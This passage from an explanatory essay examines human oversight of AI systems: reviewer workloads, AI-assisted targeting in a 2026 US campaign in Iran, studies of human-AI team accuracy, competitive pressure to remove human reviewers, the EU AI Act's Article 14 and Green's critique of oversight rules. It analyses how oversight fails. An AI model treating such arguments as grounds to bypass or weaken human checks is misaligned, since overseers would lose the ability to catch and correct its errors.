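Sixteen reviewers would also have almost no slack, since they would be busy 97.5% of the time. In the simplest standard model of queues, where items arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a change would wait an average of 17 minutes before anyone opened it. With 18 reviewers, the wait would fall to about a minute and a half. A manager who hires exactly enough people for the average hour will see work pile up, and the reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

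A lone reviewer can do much better if she doesn't pick changes at random. Suppose only six of the 120 changes each hour touch the payment code, but those six contain 80% of the serious defects. She could review all six in 47 minutes and would catch 0.8 × 39% = 31% of the serious defects. This result depends on knowing where the serious defects are, and if an agent sorts the changes and misclassifies a dangerous one, she will never see it.

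The time needed per item may also rise as agents take on longer tasks, which tend to produce larger changes that take longer to review. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stated in February that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

### A thousand targets in a day

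The US military's bombing of Iran in 2026 raises the same question with far more at stake. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, says that US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that with AI, processes that once took hours or days took seconds.

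If one person had reviewed the first 1,000 targets without a break, she would have had about 86 seconds for each (86,400 seconds / 1,000 targets). Over the whole 38 days, she would have averaged just over four minutes per target.

That calculation doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. With 50 reviewers on duty at all times, each target could have had 72 minutes of one person's attention, or 24 minutes from each of three people. The military may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the number of people who use the software, but most of them may have no role in approving targets. Nobody can conclude that review was too fast without knowing how many reviewers there were, how many hours they worked and what checks each target required.

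*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that operators' time to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He may be right, but outsiders can't check this without the staffing figures.

The worst known mistake came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths. Accounts of the cause differ:

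- Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

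The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The accounts could all be partly true, since somebody may have failed to update a database, which led the software to recommend a target that a person then approved. If a person made the final decision, that settles only who had authority. That person may have had too little time, or enough time but the wrong information, in which case studying the same file for longer wouldn't have saved the school.

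Such mistakes predate AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. Lewis sees the biggest risk in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." Auditing can't undo a strike, but a military that struck 13,000 targets in 38 days had many chances to apply lessons from the first thousand strikes to later ones.

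### What a person does to performance

A company might put a person in an agent's role because it expects people and AI to do better together than either would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that the combination generally beat people working alone, but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

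The combinations tended to lose performance when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something, such as a text. It also mattered who was better to begin with. Two of the tasks show the pattern:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

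People who were good at identifying birds seem to have known when to overrule the AI. With the hotel reviews, people too often overruled it when it was right.

A simple formula shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Let *a* be the share of the agent's outputs that are correct, *c* the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer puts right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Her review changes the share of correct outputs by

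(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *f*

Suppose she puts right 39% of the wrong outputs and spoils 2% of the correct ones.

| Agent's accuracy alone | Change after her review |
|---|---|
| 90% | +2.1 percentage points |
| 95% | About 0 |
| 97% | −0.8 |
| 99% | −1.6 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She starts to do more harm than good only because a better agent leaves her fewer mistakes to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. However, the formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each mistake she fixes would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, she is still well worth having when the agent is 97% accurate.

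The AI systems in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected were much weaker than today's. If the pattern in those experiments still holds, adding a person will now lower performance on more tasks than it did then. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands fits that prediction, since human approval added almost nothing to the automated check.

By contrast, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups mixing people and AI models diagnosed cases more accurately than groups of either kind, because people and models made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. The analysis covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. These were realistic descriptions, not patients, so the benefit in a clinic may be smaller.

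The arrangement probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's testers approved or refused what an agent proposed, whereas a person in a mixed group makes her own diagnosis. At the shop, the programmer and the coder agent could each write the refund calculation, and software could run both versions on thousands of past orders and list the cases where the results differ. This would use her skill much better than having her approve the agent's version, but it would take as long as writing the code, so she could do it for only a few critical pieces.

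### The pressure to remove people

Suppose an agent takes two minutes to write a change and a person takes 7.8 minutes to review it. The review takes up about 80% of the 9.8-minute total. Making the agent ten times faster would cut the total only to 8 minutes, but removing the reviewer would cut it to 2. As agents get faster, people account for a larger share of the remaining time, so a company that wants more speed has little else to cut.

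Cost and competition add to the pressure. Sixteen reviewers cost much more than a second automated check. If one shop releases repairs within minutes and its rival waits for a person, the rival may decide to stop waiting. Military commanders have an even stronger reason not to wait, and Cooper praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react."

Removing the person is sometimes plainly right. Brennan reports that AI cut the time it takes threat warnings to reach American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. If a person spent a minute checking each warning, it would take at least twenty times as long to arrive, and the crew can already judge whether to turn away.

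But the process can also reinforce itself. Once a company removes people from a role, they get out of practice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The next time the company compares people with agents, the people do worse, which seems to justify removing them from the next role. Each comparison will be accurate, but it won't show that the company's earlier decisions helped produce the result.

Average performance also does not capture some of the reasons for having a person in a role. A company may want somebody who can refuse an order that is efficient but wrong, or who can keep the work going when the agents fail. A test of a thousand ordinary cases may not show these benefits, so a company that relies on such tests will tend to undervalue them.

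### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act pushes in the opposite direction. Article 14, which is available on the official site EUR-Lex, requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
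- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

The first three abilities are mostly about capacity, and the last two give the overseer authority. The Article says less about notice, because it expects the overseer to detect problems by monitoring the system, which is the part of the job that people do worst. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, the Article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

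The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't specify how many cases one person may handle or how many mistakes that person must catch. An organization could therefore choose overseers who meet all three requirements and still have too few of them.

High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, as well as safety components of certain products. The gift-card pipeline probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a system like Maven even if a European army used it.

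Article 14 does not apply yet either. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules shortly before then, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

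The amendments weaken the requirements in a few other ways:

- If a company has already put a system on the market when the rules start, it can generally keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design.
- The European Commission can limit the oversight requirement for certain products if other EU law protects people at least as well.
- Employers must support their staff in learning about AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

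The last change matters for capacity, although the separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems will still apply once those rules start.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

The legal scholar's usual question is whether a system has a human overseer. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, asked whether overseers can do what the rules expect. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argued roughly as follows:

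1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this well.
3. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
4. But they make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the person who will check it.
5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

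Green has also said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

He would move most of the responsibility from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

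Much of the evidence from students, pilots, doctors and programmers supports Green's second step, but defenders of oversight rules could reply, among other things, that poor review may still be better than none. Michigan's unemployment system, for example, was wrong less often when a person reviewed its fraud accusations. Green could answer that the system was still wrong so often that it should never have been used, and that having reviewers may have made it look acceptable.

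Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias by name, which makes it better than a rule that only requires a human. But awareness has only a modest effect, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students didn't help them notice what the aid had missed.

Catching errors isn't the only reason to have a person in the pipeline. Crootof and colleagues list eight others, and a person who explains a decision to someone it has harmed may be worth having even if she rarely changes the outcome. These reasons justify some human roles, but they don't justify telling the public that the person makes the algorithm safe.

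Institutional review mostly takes place before an agency starts using an algorithm, so somebody still has to notice when a system that worked well last year starts to fail as circumstances change. The two approaches therefore complement each other better than Green's criticism may suggest, and his demand for evidence would improve individual review. For example, an agency that expected 3,000 cases a day and had five reviewers working eight hours each would have to explain what a reviewer can learn about a case in 48 seconds.
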